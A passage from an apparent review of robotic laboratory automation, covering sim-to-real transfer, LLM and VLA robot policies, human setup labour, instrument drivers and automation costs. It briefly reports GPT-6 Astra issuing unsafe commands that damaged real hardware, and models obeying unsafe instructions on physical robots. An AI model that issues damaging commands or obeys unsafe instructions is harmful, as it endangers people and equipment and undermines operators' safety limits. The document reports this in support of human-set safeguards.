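SmolVLA's average success rate rose from 40.4% to 71.8%, while ACT's barely changed, from 60.3% to 59.0%. But ACT's success at putting a tube on a balance fell from 58% to 3%, and at putting a pipette in its rack from 67% to 5%. An error of a few millimetres probably matters little when the robot picks up a dish, but a lot when it has to release a tube in exactly the right place. These results all come from simulation, and *Pipette* leaves tests on a real robot to future work.

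System identification adjusts the simulator to match one real bench. Somebody records a real motion *y*<sub>real</sub>(*t*), and software searches for the parameters θ that minimise

Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖ *y*<sub>real</sub>(*t*) − *y*<sub>sim</sub>(*t*, θ) ‖².

If a dish that starts at 0.5 m/s slides 60 mm across the bench before it stops, its friction coefficient is *v*²/(2*gd*) = 0.5² / (2 × 9.81 × 0.06) ≈ 0.21, and the developer can enter that value. Tobuschat and colleagues did something similar when they corrected the software model of their KUKA arm.

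Fitting a simulator's parameters to measurements can't add a physical effect that the simulator lacks. If the simulated arm can't bend, the fit may compensate for the real arm's sag under a full bottle with a false zero-offset, which will be wrong as soon as the arm puts the bottle down. Parameters such as friction can also change after they are measured, for example when somebody spills soap. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* describes system identification as having effectively reduced the physical part of the gap between simulation and reality. That seems optimistic for a laboratory, given how much Tiwari and colleagues' friction measurements on glass varied, though it may be true for rigid objects on a dry table.

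Developers can also train on real and simulated data together, minimising a weighted sum of the errors on both:

*L* = *w* *L*<sub>real</sub> + (1 − *w*) *L*<sub>sim</sub>.

LabVLA's training combined about 572,000 recorded robot trajectories with simulated laboratory work. The recordings contain real contact and sensor noise, but such collections rarely include pipettes, centrifuges or transparent liquids. Simulation adds objects that the recordings lack. The network therefore has to combine what it learned about real contact from household objects with what it learned about labware from simulation, and that combination may not be right for a wet beaker.

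### From simulated laboratories to a real bench

*AutoBio* (Lan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated biology laboratory with digital copies of real instruments. *Pipette* counts 16 tasks in it, and *LabDex* (2026) notes that it tests VLAs at several levels of difficulty and renders transparent materials. *AutoBio* and *Pipette* both measure performance in simulation, which doesn't establish how often the same VLAs would succeed on a bench. *Labimus* also leaves transfer to real robots for future work. In its simulated chemistry laboratory, networks that completed a task often missed the quantitative tolerances, which a success rate based only on task completion would not show.

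LabVLA has been tested both in simulation and in the real world. In LabUtopia, another laboratory simulator, it pressed buttons in every familiar scene and transported beakers in 86% of them, but it picked up labware in only 49% and poured liquid in 43%. Ren and colleagues attribute the poor pouring partly to a lack of feedback about the liquid level. More simulated data can help, at least within the simulator. X-VLA, a smaller network, poured successfully in 25% of unfamiliar scenes before training on RoboGenesis data and in 65% afterwards.

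Ren and colleagues then tested LabVLA on a real Franka arm with four tasks: shaking a liquid, pouring it, using a magnetic stirrer, and inserting and removing a funnel. They recorded 50 demonstrations of each task on the bench, with the objects inside a 5 × 5 cm area. DreamZero and π<sub>0.5</sub> are general robot networks. Each percentage comes from 200 trials.

| Condition | LabVLA | DreamZero | π<sub>0.5</sub> |
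|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar positions, clear bench | 86.5% | 87.0% | 85.0% |
| Familiar positions, cluttered bench | 80.0% | 81.0% | 76.5% |
| New positions, clear bench | 80.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| New positions, cluttered bench | 74.0% | 75.5% | 71.5% |

The general network π<sub>0.5</sub> scored only 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points below LabVLA in every condition. Over all 800 trials, π<sub>0.5</sub> averaged 77.5% and LabVLA 80.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Ren and colleagues conclude that simulated pretraining transfers to physical hardware, but they didn't test LabVLA on the real arm without that pretraining. The 50 real demonstrations per task may account for most of its success.

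Real scores aren't always lower than simulated ones. LabVLA poured successfully in 86% of real trials under the easiest condition, in which objects stayed within a 5 cm square. That is twice its rate in the LabUtopia simulation, but the two pouring tasks differ, and objects are easier to handle when they stay within such a small area.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation and on real arms

A general language model can control a robot without any training in a robot simulator, so it might avoid part of this gap. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. The model chose gripper poses from colour images, without depth measurements, and had up to 100 calls per episode. It succeeded in 472 of 2,100 episodes (22.5%) and ranked above all 40 published robot networks. The best network reached 19.3%, but the networks did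 not receive the written descriptions of the tasks and their scoring that Astra did. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash used the same interface as Astra but succeeded in only 0.9% and 1.9% of episodes, so the interface alone can't explain Astra's lead.

Astra did worst at the kind of precise work that laboratories need. It never completed the tube-insertion task in 50 episodes, compared with 59% for the best network, and it poured liquid into a cup in 4% of episodes, compared with 42%. It did better at pushing a T-shaped block into position, succeeding in 60% of episodes, while no published network exceeded 1%.

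Zhang and colleagues also ran the real-arm tests mentioned earlier, which they stopped after Astra's unsafe commands damaged the hardware. Nobody was hurt. The 33 recorded trials they kept cover 12 tasks on three types of arm. One bowl-stacking trial succeeded completely, and four other trials earned partial credit.

The low success rate isn't all due to the sim-to-real gap, since Astra had already failed at some of these tasks in simulation. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the 33 trials are a selected sample and can't be used to measure real-world reliability. The two settings differ more clearly in the damage done by a collision, which loses one episode in simulation but can end the experiment on a bench.

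*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes a more direct comparison, LLM4Robot-Bench, which used the same 16 tasks in simulation and on hardware, with three trials of each. The number of successes matched on 10 tasks, but seven of these had no successes in either setting, so the counts matched on only three of the nine tasks with any success. On hardware, Astra succeeded in 12 of 15 placement and alignment trials, but in none of the 12 that required it to regulate force while the contact changed.

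Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, had much more success with Astra on real arms. Astra's success rate was at least 80% in seven of eight task configurations. The times and costs below are averages over successful trials.

| Task | Successes | Time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling four pairs of parts | 8 of 10 | 37.2 min | $16.62 |
| Building a pyramid | 10 of 10 | 21.6 min | $11.69 |
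| Building two towers | 10 of 10 | 20.6 min | $9.92 |
| Building a six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28.2 min | $14.93 |
| Turning six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 37.9 min | $21.07 |
| Throwing an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11.1 min | $8.24 |
| Folding a towel, one end at a time | 5 of 5 | 50.8 min | $24.14 |
| Folding a towel, both ends together | 3 of 5 | 21.4 min | $7.46 |

The assembly parts had 0.7 to 2.8 mm of clearance on each side, which is tight but looser than the 0.5 mm around the tube in the earlier error budget. A faster version, which runs short sequences of routine steps without consulting the model after each one, succeeded in 24 of 25 trials across five of the configurations and cut the average assembly time to 7.6 minutes.

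The two teams tested the same model, Astra, under very different conditions. Jia and colleagues gave it a calibrated depth camera on the robot's wrist and up to two hours per trial. Their agent could write programs, measure the scene and take more pictures as needed. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, Astra completed a block tower in only 2% of episodes. The towers and arms differed, so the comparison is rough, but the interface may have mattered more than whether the blocks were real.

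Jia and colleagues also tested ASPIRE, an earlier system that finishes its program before the run. ASPIRE develops the program in simulation, revises it on the real robot, and then leaves it fixed. In the test, it used the same model and robot commands as their own agent.

| Task | ASPIRE, simulation | ASPIRE, real arm | Jia and colleagues' agent, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling two pairs | 25 of 25 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
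| Assembling four pairs | 20 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Building a pyramid | 25 of 25 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A program that never failed in simulation could fail nine times out of ten on the bench. Letting the model respond during the run raised successes on the real arm from 3 to 23 out of 25 across the three tasks. This supports the stronger bottleneck claim, because only the model's access to feedback changed, not the model itself. But the feedback helped only because the model could interpret a failed insertion and choose a different approach.

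Some changes to the robot are easier to correct for than others. Zhang and colleagues picked eight simulated pick-up scenes that Astra had solved and altered the images or commands without explanation. Astra solved all eight when every image was upside down and four when the signs of the coordinates were reversed, although the permitted ranges in its instructions gave a clue to the reversal. It solved three when every move had a new random offset averaging 10 cm, which no single correction can cancel.

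Examples from another scene didn't help Astra. Across 340 matched episodes, it succeeded in 22.9% without a demonstration, in 17.9% with images and gripper poses from a different layout of the same task, and in 12.9% with a written description of the motion. It may have done worse with examples because it copied positions that were wrong for the new layout.

### One bottle cap in two laboratories

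In *WetRobo*, Oikawa, Endo and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between two real biology laboratories, Lab X and Lab Y. WetRobo is a kit containing a Piper arm, basic control code, written operating rules and 15 recorded demonstrations per task. It also specifies an incubator, a reagent bottle and a Petri dish that work with the arm. The user gives a coding agent a short instruction, and the agent writes whatever programs the local bench requires. In these tests, the agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol.

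After the agent had learned to lift a Petri dish lid, both laboratories started from the resulting code and told the agent to "Lift the bottle cap."

| | Lab X | Lab Y |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | String-driven, no effort reading | Piper's own, with effort reading |
| Cameras | Two | Three |
| Average image brightness (0–255) | 130 | 107 |
| Time to first grasp | 1 h 2 min | 48 min 43 s |
| Tokens | 41.4 million | 23.0 million |

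The bench colour and the orientation of the arm and equipment also differed. Jia and colleagues paid about $0.55 per million tokens (the small pieces of text and image data that a model processes) for the same model. At that rate, the cap would have cost about $23 in Lab X and $13 in Lab Y.

In Lab Y, the agent wrote a program that found the cap by looking for a white area above the magenta liquid in the bottle, and read the cap's distance from a depth image. It then made three test movements, one along each axis, and used the shifts in the images to calculate a local image Jacobian for each camera. This let it correct its aim without knowing in advance where the cameras were.

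The arm approached in small steps. Once, the bottle moved in the image although joint torque stayed within its limit. The agent took this as contact and backed the arm off by half a step. It closed the jaws when they looked ready in the images, but missed the cap on three closures in all. Each time, the jaws closed as far as commanded, the effort stayed at the level of an empty grip, and the images showed the jaws above or beside the cap.

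The agent backed the arm away, turned it and wrote a new motion routine that kept the wrist still while centring the jaws. When it next closed the jaws, it commanded an opening of 0.50 on a scale where 1 is fully open, but they stopped at 0.68. The effort reading was 1.05 N·m, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 N·m for an empty grip, so something solid was between the jaws. The agent twisted the cap three times and confirmed the grip with a short lift.

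The program from Lab Y would not have worked unchanged in Lab X, where the gripper had no effort reading and the agent judged the grip from the jaw opening and images. The agent in Lab X got the layout from a printed marker and a depth image, and checked each planned motion for collisions in a simulated copy of the bench before moving the arm. It did not use the simulator for training. Collision checking needs only roughly correct shapes and positions, so errors in simulated friction or liquids matter much less.

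Oikawa and colleagues compared the agent with the VLA π<sub>0.5</sub>, which they had trained further on 25 demonstrations from Lab X. The VLA removed the cap in Lab X but failed in Lab Y, where the agent succeeded. The comparison favours the agent because it had 49 minutes to study the new bench, while the VLA received no data from Lab Y and had to use an unfamiliar gripper. The comparison is still realistic for a laboratory that wants to avoid recording its own demonstrations. Oikawa and colleagues ran only one adaptation in each laboratory, so the chance that another attempt would succeed is unknown.

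Opening the incubator door was harder. In Lab X, the agent aligned the gripper using a red label on the door, but it kept losing its hold on the recessed handle. It eventually found that shadows had misled its estimates of the door's angle, so it used depth data instead. It also tested its hold with a 5 mm pull before opening the door further. Once the program worked, a repeat in the same laboratory took 3 minutes 27 seconds.

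In Lab Y, the agent couldn't reliably align the gripper using the head camera. It stopped before touching the incubator and returned the arm to its starting position, leaving the door shut.

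## The human engineering that prepares and maintains the workspace

WetRobo's kit specified equipment that suits the arm, and people set up the arm and cameras in both laboratories before anyone told the agent to lift the bottle cap. Accounts of autonomous experiments often begin after this kind of work. It takes time and money, and much of it continues for as long as the robot runs.

### What people do before, during and after a run

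People first choose equipment that the robot can reach and operate. WetRobo's arm kept losing its hold on a recessed door handle, so a laboratory that buys an incubator for a robot might look for a bar handle. Machines designed for people may also need modification. At A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, researchers had to rig a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

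Next, people secure the equipment, add holders and teach the arm its positions. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated laboratories often hard-code their arms' movements around precise fixtures and objects in predefined places.

Each instrument also needs a driver, software that translates a program's commands into ones the instrument accepts. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) notes that connecting chemistry instruments, procedures and data takes substantial iterative engineering, in addition to automating the written protocol. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a language model that controlled a coating machine through 17 software tools, using calibration constants that people had supplied. Its supplement also lists who made each decision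 while the machine was in use, and other studies should include the same record.

Even with drivers in place, someone has to program each new experiment. A scientist and an engineer at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) can take weeks to design one experiment for a single robot, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026).

People must also set safety limits that the model can't override. The agent in *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does much of its own setup, but the researchers still cap the arm's speed, stop it when its sensors detect unexpected force, and give operators a separate control that halts everything. The paper warns against relying on the model to refuse unsafe instructions, because GPT-6 Astra and other models have obeyed such instructions in tests on physical robots.

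Cameras need a clear view and steady lighting, because shadows and glare can cause wrong readings. Liquid handlers usually have no visual check of their containers, so they need labware definitions, which are files that give the dimensions of each plate, tube and tip. Bai and colleagues used two kinds of 96-well plate, 19 mm and 45 mm tall. If the file describes the short plate but the tall one is on the deck, a pipette moving 5 mm above the expected rim will hit the plate 21 mm below its top.

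Consumables run out quickly. If each of 96 wells receives five liquids and every transfer uses a new tip, one plate takes 480 tips, or five full boxes. Those boxes would fill five of the eleven deck positions on a small liquid handler such as the Opentrons OT-2.

After a run, somebody has to reset the bench, which includes wiping up spills and washing vessels well enough that one sample doesn't contaminate the next. A simulator resets instantly, but if a person needs two minutes per reset, the 1,800 trials in Leet and colleagues' tests would require 60 hours of resetting. Recalibration would take additional time.

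Finally, people respond to faults. At A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder container can stop the overnight work. The robots can't always recover on their own, so a graduate student gets an email and a Slack alert, and can log in remotely to check the cameras and try to fix the problem.

Wu and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested making such repairs remotely. Operators used a six-axis computer mouse to control an arm's speed and direction while watching video from its wrist camera. They had to finish an interrupted vial transfer, replace a missing vial holder and pick up a dropped vial. Picking up the dropped vial was the hardest task because the operator had to tilt the gripper and use all six axes. Operators tended to finish sooner when separate keys controlled two of the rotations, though the study had few participants.

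After a person fixes a problem remotely, the model needs a description of what changed. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), a household robot could request help after a failed grasp. The operator moved the object by remote control and reported the result in words, and the model then updated its plan. A laboratory robot would need the same kind of report, or it might search for a vial that someone has already put back.

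Measurements of this labour are scattered, and they cover different jobs.

| Work | Reported time, staff or cost |
|---|---|
| Designing one experiment for PNNL's robot | Up to several weeks for a scientist and an engineer |
| Writing QuEra's earlier laser recovery script | Two to three weeks for four specialists |
| Teaching BioAgent the skills for its first task | 6 hours |
| Teaching the extra skills for its second task | 1 hour 54 minutes |
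| Collecting calibration data for one arm | 20 minutes to 3.5 hours, depending on the instrument |
| Adapting WetRobo to a new bench, up to its first grasp of a bottle cap | 49 to 62 minutes |
| Running a $1 million automated microbiology setup at the Innovative Genomics Institute | One automation engineer and one microbiologist |

### How a fixture replaces a search with a lookup

A fixture reduces this work during a run by doing more of it in advance. Standard 96-well plates have the same outer dimensions and the same spacing between wells. If a plate sits in a holder whose top left corner is at (*x*<sub>0</sub>, *y*<sub>0</sub>), the centre of the well in row *r* and column *c* is at

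*x* = *x*<sub>0</sub> + 14.38 + 9(*c* − 1), *y* = *y*<sub>0</sub> − 11.24 − 9(*r* − 1),

in millimetres. Once a technician has measured the corner, the machine can find all 96 wells without a camera. The last well, in row 8 and column 12, is always 113.38 mm to the right of the corner and 74.24 mm below it.

With 0.25 mm of clearance on each side, the holder also keeps the plate within 0.25 mm of centre and limits its rotation to about 0.2°. The camera-based error in the earlier Petri dish example was 5.7 mm, more than 20 times as large. If the holder has a funnel-shaped opening that is 3 mm wider on each side at the top, its sloping walls can guide the plate into position even when the arm is almost 3 mm off.

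The lookup works only if the right object is in the holder. If the plate is missing or reversed, the calculated coordinates stay the same and the robot carries on. A switch under the plate can detect that it is missing, but detecting a reversed plate takes a camera or a barcode. A notch that only fits one way can prevent the plate from being reversed.

A fixture also makes the bench less flexible. It usually fits one shape of container and takes up space between experiments. When a scientist switches to a different tube, someone may have to make a new holder, teach the arm its position and test the transfer again. A dropped vial has no stored position, so a robot that works only by lookup can't pick it up.

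Agents may make new fixtures easier to produce. Bai and colleagues needed a holder to keep vials steady in a device that illuminates them and stirs their contents. Their agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, designed a plastic holder with three openings to fit an empty slot in the device and made it on a 3D printer. It predicted where the part would lie on the print bed and refined that estimate with a wrist camera. An arm then placed the holder in the slot, with a small sideways correction, and pressed it down with its closed gripper. Two arms passed a vial between them and put it in the holder, and the agent then stirred the sample for 60 seconds.

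### Arranging containers from a written protocol

Holders don't determine which container goes where. An OT-2 deck has 11 positions, so there are about 6.7 million ways to arrange eight different items. Maholo, a two-armed laboratory robot, has 189 positions, which gives more than 10<sup>18</sup> arrangements. Most would work badly, for example because they put a waste container next to a reagent.

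In *Constraint-aware labware layout generation from natural language for heterogeneous laboratory robots*, Tahara-Arai, Inagaki and colleagues (2026) divided the labware layout task between a language model and an ordinary search program. The model reads the protocol and lists the required items. The program then gives each item one of its allowed positions, uses no position twice, and rejects layouts that put incompatible items next to each other. It places the items with the fewest allowed positions first, which rules out many bad layouts early.

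The system was tested ten times on each of two OT-2 protocols, one for mixing coloured water and one for preparing samples for qPCR, which measures DNA by copying it in repeated cycles.

| Stage reached | Coloured water | qPCR preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct list of items | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Valid layout | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Robot program that passed a software check | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

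The search program found a layout whenever it received a correct list. In the qPCR test, the containers nearly filled the deck, so Tahara-Arai and colleagues dropped their own rules about which items to keep apart. The test therefore shows only that the program could fit the items on the deck.

All ten failures across the two protocols happened before the robot moved. In five of the qPCR trials, the model ran out of room for its growing instructions and earlier outputs, and in the other four it used container names that the OT-2 software didn't recognise. Better calibration wouldn't have prevented these failures. The model was OpenAI's o1-preview, which is now far out of date, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

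The one valid qPCR program worked well on the robot. For one gene, samples with DNA gave a signal after about 19 cycles, and samples without it after about 35. Each cycle roughly doubles the DNA, so a gap of about 16 cycles corresponds to a factor of tens of thousands in the amount of DNA.

People did much of the work around that run. They thawed and diluted the DNA, filled two plates with water and primers, mixed the main reagents and loaded the deck. Afterwards the plate had to be sealed, spun in a centrifuge and moved to the measuring instrument. In a third experiment, in which Maholo transferred living cells to a new plate, the researchers wrote the robot's motion protocol by hand.

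People also had to write the layout rules, listing every pair of items that shouldn't be neighbours. Tahara-Arai and colleagues say this work is a substantial share of the effort of deploying the system. They propose reusable rules such as "separate all waste containers from reagents", which would spread that effort over many protocols.

### AutoLabs and the gap between instructions and execution

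AutoLabs, PNNL's system, is meant to reduce the weeks of discussion between scientist and engineer. A scientist describes an experiment in ordinary language, and a team of language-model agents turns it into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that mixes, heats, stirs and filters samples. One agent clarifies the request, and others calculate the chemical amounts, arrange the vials and set the heating, stirring and timing. A supervising agent coordinates them.

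PNNL reports that AutoLabs successfully translated all five test experiments, which ranged from simple mixtures to a timed reaction across several plates. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the final version always produced instructions that loaded correctly for the first four experiments, with occasional problems in the fifth. But the physical robot fully executed only two of the five.

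That counts kinds of experiment, not repeated attempts, so it isn't a 40% success rate in the usual sense. It shows that a file can load correctly without leading to a complete experiment, but not whether the remaining problems were in the hardware or the instructions.

AutoLabs checks its own instructions before sending them to the robot. Using a checklist improved the order and handling of steps, while an open-ended review caught more errors in chemical amounts but sometimes added unnecessary steps. Giving the agents earlier procedures as examples improved results in one configuration but worsened them in another, because some of the retrieved text was irrelevant or contradictory.

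Human help improved AutoLabs' results only when the person knew the machine. An expert engineer working with the system did much better than the system alone, but non-experts who answered its questions got less accurate results than it produced without their answers. Even the expert overlooked errors, including missing stirring commands, cap settings on the wrong plate and an extra delay that disabled a timed experiment. These mistakes were in the instructions, and ordinary software could easily catch a few of them, for example by flagging a stirring step that has no speed.

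### A common driver for laboratory instruments

The Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which Anthropic opened to a first group of users in August 2026, is meant to reduce the work of connecting instruments. Three control programs and ten instruments may need as many as 30 separate connections without a common standard, but 13 are enough if they all follow the same one, because each program and instrument then needs only one connection.

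MHS is built around a driver that reduces each device to simple commands. "Read" obtains a value, such as the current temperature, and "write" changes one, such as the target temperature. The driver also lets an agent find the device on the network and get a standard-format description of what it does.

A list of commands leaves out much of what an experienced operator knows. Code may not include a robot arm's weight, for example, which an agent needs to know to move the arm safely. MHS drivers therefore contain tags in which users describe such facts in ordinary language. Users can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about the equipment. The driver uses this information to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

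An agent can then operate the device with typed commands, program code or the Model Context Protocol, a common way to give models access to tools. Code suits long or fast procedures, like the laser alignment described earlier, and one program can combine commands for several devices.

Anthropic says that integrating a laboratory's hardware typically takes weeks or months and that MHS cuts this to hours or minutes. Early users' accounts make a large time saving plausible. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent coordinated instruments on three computers with incompatible interfaces. At the Janelia Research Campus, a scientist used MHS to unify a microscope setup that had needed seven different vendors' programs. But Anthropic developed the standard, and it gives no timed comparison of the same installation done with and without MHS. Carnegie Mellon's "three times faster" figure refers to running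 the experiments, not setting them up.

MHS doesn't yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface, such as the ordinary hot plate in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic is asking manufacturers to add drivers. A robot can operate a device without a driver by using its knobs and display, as theirs did, but this creates grasping and sensing problems that a driver avoids.

Laboratory staff also have to arrange the physical layout. A driver can open an incubator door, but it can't move the incubator within reach of the arm, fill a reagent bottle or make a plate holder. If somebody moves an instrument after writing its tags, they may have to update any positions stored in the tags.

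Sending a standard command also doesn't guarantee that the device carries it out. Bai and colleagues found that some instruments failed without returning an error, so their agent couldn't distinguish success from failure. A laboratory still has to add a sensor or camera to check the result.

### What models achieve once people have prepared the equipment

The best-known results come from laboratories that had already done this preparation. In a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a laboratory-automation company, GPT-5 designed experiments to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein without living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran the reactions and returned the data. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the project tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months and cut the cost of the protein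 by about 40% compared with an earlier published result. The model took about an hour per cycle to analyse the data and propose new experiments.

GPT-5 never had to find a well or grasp a plate. It had to choose mixtures that the machines could make, and it didn't always manage that. The volume of water in a reaction is

*V*<sub>water</sub> = *V*<sub>total</sub> − Σ*V*<sub>reagents</sub>.

GPT-5 tried to use so many of the new reagents the team offered that the required volume of water became negative. Ginkgo's technicians noticed and ran the reactions at a slightly larger volume. For example, if the reagents came to 10.5 µL in a planned 10 µL reaction, running it at 10.5 µL would dilute everything by about 5%. This kept the experiment going, but a simple check could have sent the design back to the model first.

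Ginkgo's equipment is made up of modular carts with robotic arms, which can move plates of 384 samples between more than 100 instruments. One system it supplied to PNNL cost $47 million. Outside scientists can also send experiments to Ginkgo's own laboratory, from $39 per run, so many users share the cost of preparing and maintaining the machines.

In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), Google's researchers connected their AI system, Co-Scientist, to a furnace for chemical vapour deposition, in which hot gases react and leave a solid behind. Co-Scientist designed a recipe for growing MXenes, very thin layers of metal combined with carbon or nitrogen, from safe starting materials. The furnace produced a layered material with important structural similarities to MXenes. This result is promising, but structural similarity doesn't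 prove that the material is an MXene. The furnace was only semi-automated, so people probably still had to do some of the work by hand.

*Qumus* (2026) makes a more ambitious claim, that the small robotic laboratory it describes needs people only "to provide raw materials and electricity". The laboratory makes graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon. After a user asks for a flake, the system peels thin layers from a piece of graphite, searches for a suitable one and records it. The claim is believable for a run in a laboratory built for that purpose, but it leaves out the work of building the laboratory.

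Bai and colleagues' agent did more of the preparation itself. It wrote and checked a 236-command program that had an OT-2 mix ingredients for quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals) in a 96-well plate. A robot arm then carried the plate through 19 stages to a sealing machine and an optical reader. The agent also added a missing way to control the arm's joints and used camera images and force readings to develop the plate-handling routines.

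People still made the stock solutions, pipetted them into the source plate, supplied the initial information about the laboratory and approved the plan. Each instrument already had a documented software interface, which many laboratories would have to build.

On another platform, which pumps chemicals through narrow tubes under a lamp, the agent built a digital model of the equipment and its 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes. In 12 tests of 5 to 10 minutes each, the calibrated model predicted to within 1.4 seconds when liquid would pass downstream sensors. But the camera couldn't show how far a needle should descend into a vial, so an operator had to help. The agents also sometimes acted on unclear assumptions or exchanged conflicting messages until a person intervened.

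### When automation repays its setup cost

A common argument against automating research is that most bench work changes too often. If setting up a procedure costs *S*, a manual run costs *m* and a robot run costs *r*, automation starts to save money after

*n* = *S* / (*m* − *r*)

runs. A factory may repeat a procedure thousands of times, but a scientist often looks at the first result and changes the next experiment. It can then make sense to leave an expensive liquid handler unused and pipette by hand.

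Coding agents mainly reduce the programming part of *S*. Suppose setup takes an engineer 40 hours at $100 an hour, with 30 hours for programming and 10 for fixtures, positions and tests. A manual run takes a technician an hour and costs $60. A robot run takes 20 minutes of the technician's time for loading and cleaning, or $20. The table uses these illustrative figures. When a coding agent cuts programming to 3 hours, the table adds $50 for the model.

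| Situation | Setup cost | Saving per run | Runs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer does everything | $4,000 | $40 | 100 |
| An agent cuts programming to 3 hours | $1,350 | $40 | 34 |
| Programming costs nothing | $1,000 | $40 | 25 |
| An agent cuts programming to 3 hours, but each run needs 50 minutes of attention | $1,350 | $10 | 135 |

Even if programming were free, the physical setup would still cost money. The last case is worse than having no agent, because the robot takes too much human attention. If each run took a full hour of that attention, automation would never save money, however cheap the setup became. Reducing spills, resets and fault calls can therefore matter as much as writing programs faster.

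The calculation is too pessimistic in some respects. A robot can work overnight, and a scientist may value having the result by morning more than an hour of a technician's time. Skills also carry over from one procedure to the next. BioAgent's second task took about a third as long to teach as its first. Shared laboratories can combine small jobs from many users, although unusual samples or equipment may not fit their systems.

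Agents that can find objects and correct their own aim may also need fewer fixtures, which reduces the physical setup. WetRobo's agent adapted to a new bench in about an hour, for an estimated $13 to $23 in model costs. That would be a good price for a routine that a laboratory uses every day, but not for opening a single bottle, which a person can do in seconds.

The reply to the economic argument is therefore convincing for procedures that a laboratory repeats dozens of times, but much less so for work it does once. It is still uncertain how far agents lower the threshold in practice. Tahara-Arai and colleagues haven't yet compared their planner's speed with manual planning, and Bai and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much engineering effort their system saves.

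## Does a better model or a better-instrumented bench raise success more?

A laboratory whose robot keeps failing can spend money on a stronger model, or on better cameras, more frequent calibration and more fixtures. Which helps more depends on what the laboratory already has, according to several 2026 studies that changed either the model or the bench and kept the other fixed. The stronger bottleneck claim predicts instead that the bench is the better investment.

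### What makes something a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the factor whose improvement raises success most while the other factors stay fixed. If *S*(*m*, *b*) is the success rate of model *m* on bench *b*, the model is the bottleneck when

*S*(*m*′, *b*) − *S*(*m*, *b*) > *S*(*m*, *b*′) − *S*(*m*, *b*),

where *m*′ is a better model and *b*′ a better bench. The two improvements should be comparable, for example upgrades that cost about the same. Otherwise a large step in one will beat a small step in the other, and the comparison means little.

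The answer can depend on the starting point. Suppose a run succeeds only if the model chooses the right action, with probability *m*, and the bench lets the arm carry it out, with probability *b*. The success rate is then *mb*. With *m* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, it is 45%. Raising *m* by 0.1 brings it to 50%, while raising *b* by 0.1 brings it to 54%, so improving the bench helps more. If the two starting values are swapped, improving the model helps more.

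Sometimes a model and a bench can stand in for each other. If either a good depth camera or a clever model is enough to locate a cup, the robot fails only when both fall short, and

*S* = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*).

Raising *b* from 0.5 to 0.6 now gains 5 percentage points when *m* is 0.5, but only 1 point when *m* is 0.9. A better model makes better sensors less valuable here, whereas in the product formula it makes them more valuable. Real tasks combine both cases, because a good model can work out a missing distance but can't make a soapy flask less slippery.

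### Thirteen models with the same tools

In November 2026, Bagherieh and colleagues published the most complete test of this kind. They connected 13 models to AMP1, which calibrated its own camera in an earlier example, and tested each on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks such as putting a banana in a bowl. Every model received colour and depth images, exact camera calibration, and tools that divide the scene into objects and track them.

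Success ranged from 12.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, to 85.6% for Gemini 4 Argon. Within the Claude family, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35.2% of episodes, the newer and much cheaper Haiku 5.5 in 51.6%, and Opus 5.5 in 82.8%. Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.5 raised success by almost 48 percentage points on an unchanged bench.

The team then took information away from the models one layer at a time. The table shows the effect on Opus 5.5.

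| Information available | Success | Model calls per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Images, depth, calibration and perception tools | 82.8% | 34.8 |
| Images, depth and calibration | 81.9% | 38.7 |
| Images and calibration | 81.1% | 46.3 |
| Images only | 75.8% | 53.5 |

The first two losses are within the margin of error of about two points either way. Opus 5.5 worked out the missing positions from the images, as in the earlier calibration example. It still succeeded in 80.0% of episodes with the wrist camera alone and all the other information, so the other cameras mattered little too. For this model, sensors mainly save time, because rebuilding the missing geometry took 54% more model calls. If the calls took as long as before, the 211 seconds of reasoning in AMP1's average successful real trial would grow to about 325.

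Haiku 5.5 couldn't compensate in the same way, as a comparison of the two models shows.

| | Images only | Full sensing | Gain from sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10.7% | 51.6% | 40.9 points |
| Opus 5.5 | 75.8% | 82.8% | 7.0 points |
| Gain from the better model | 65.1 points | 31.2 points | |

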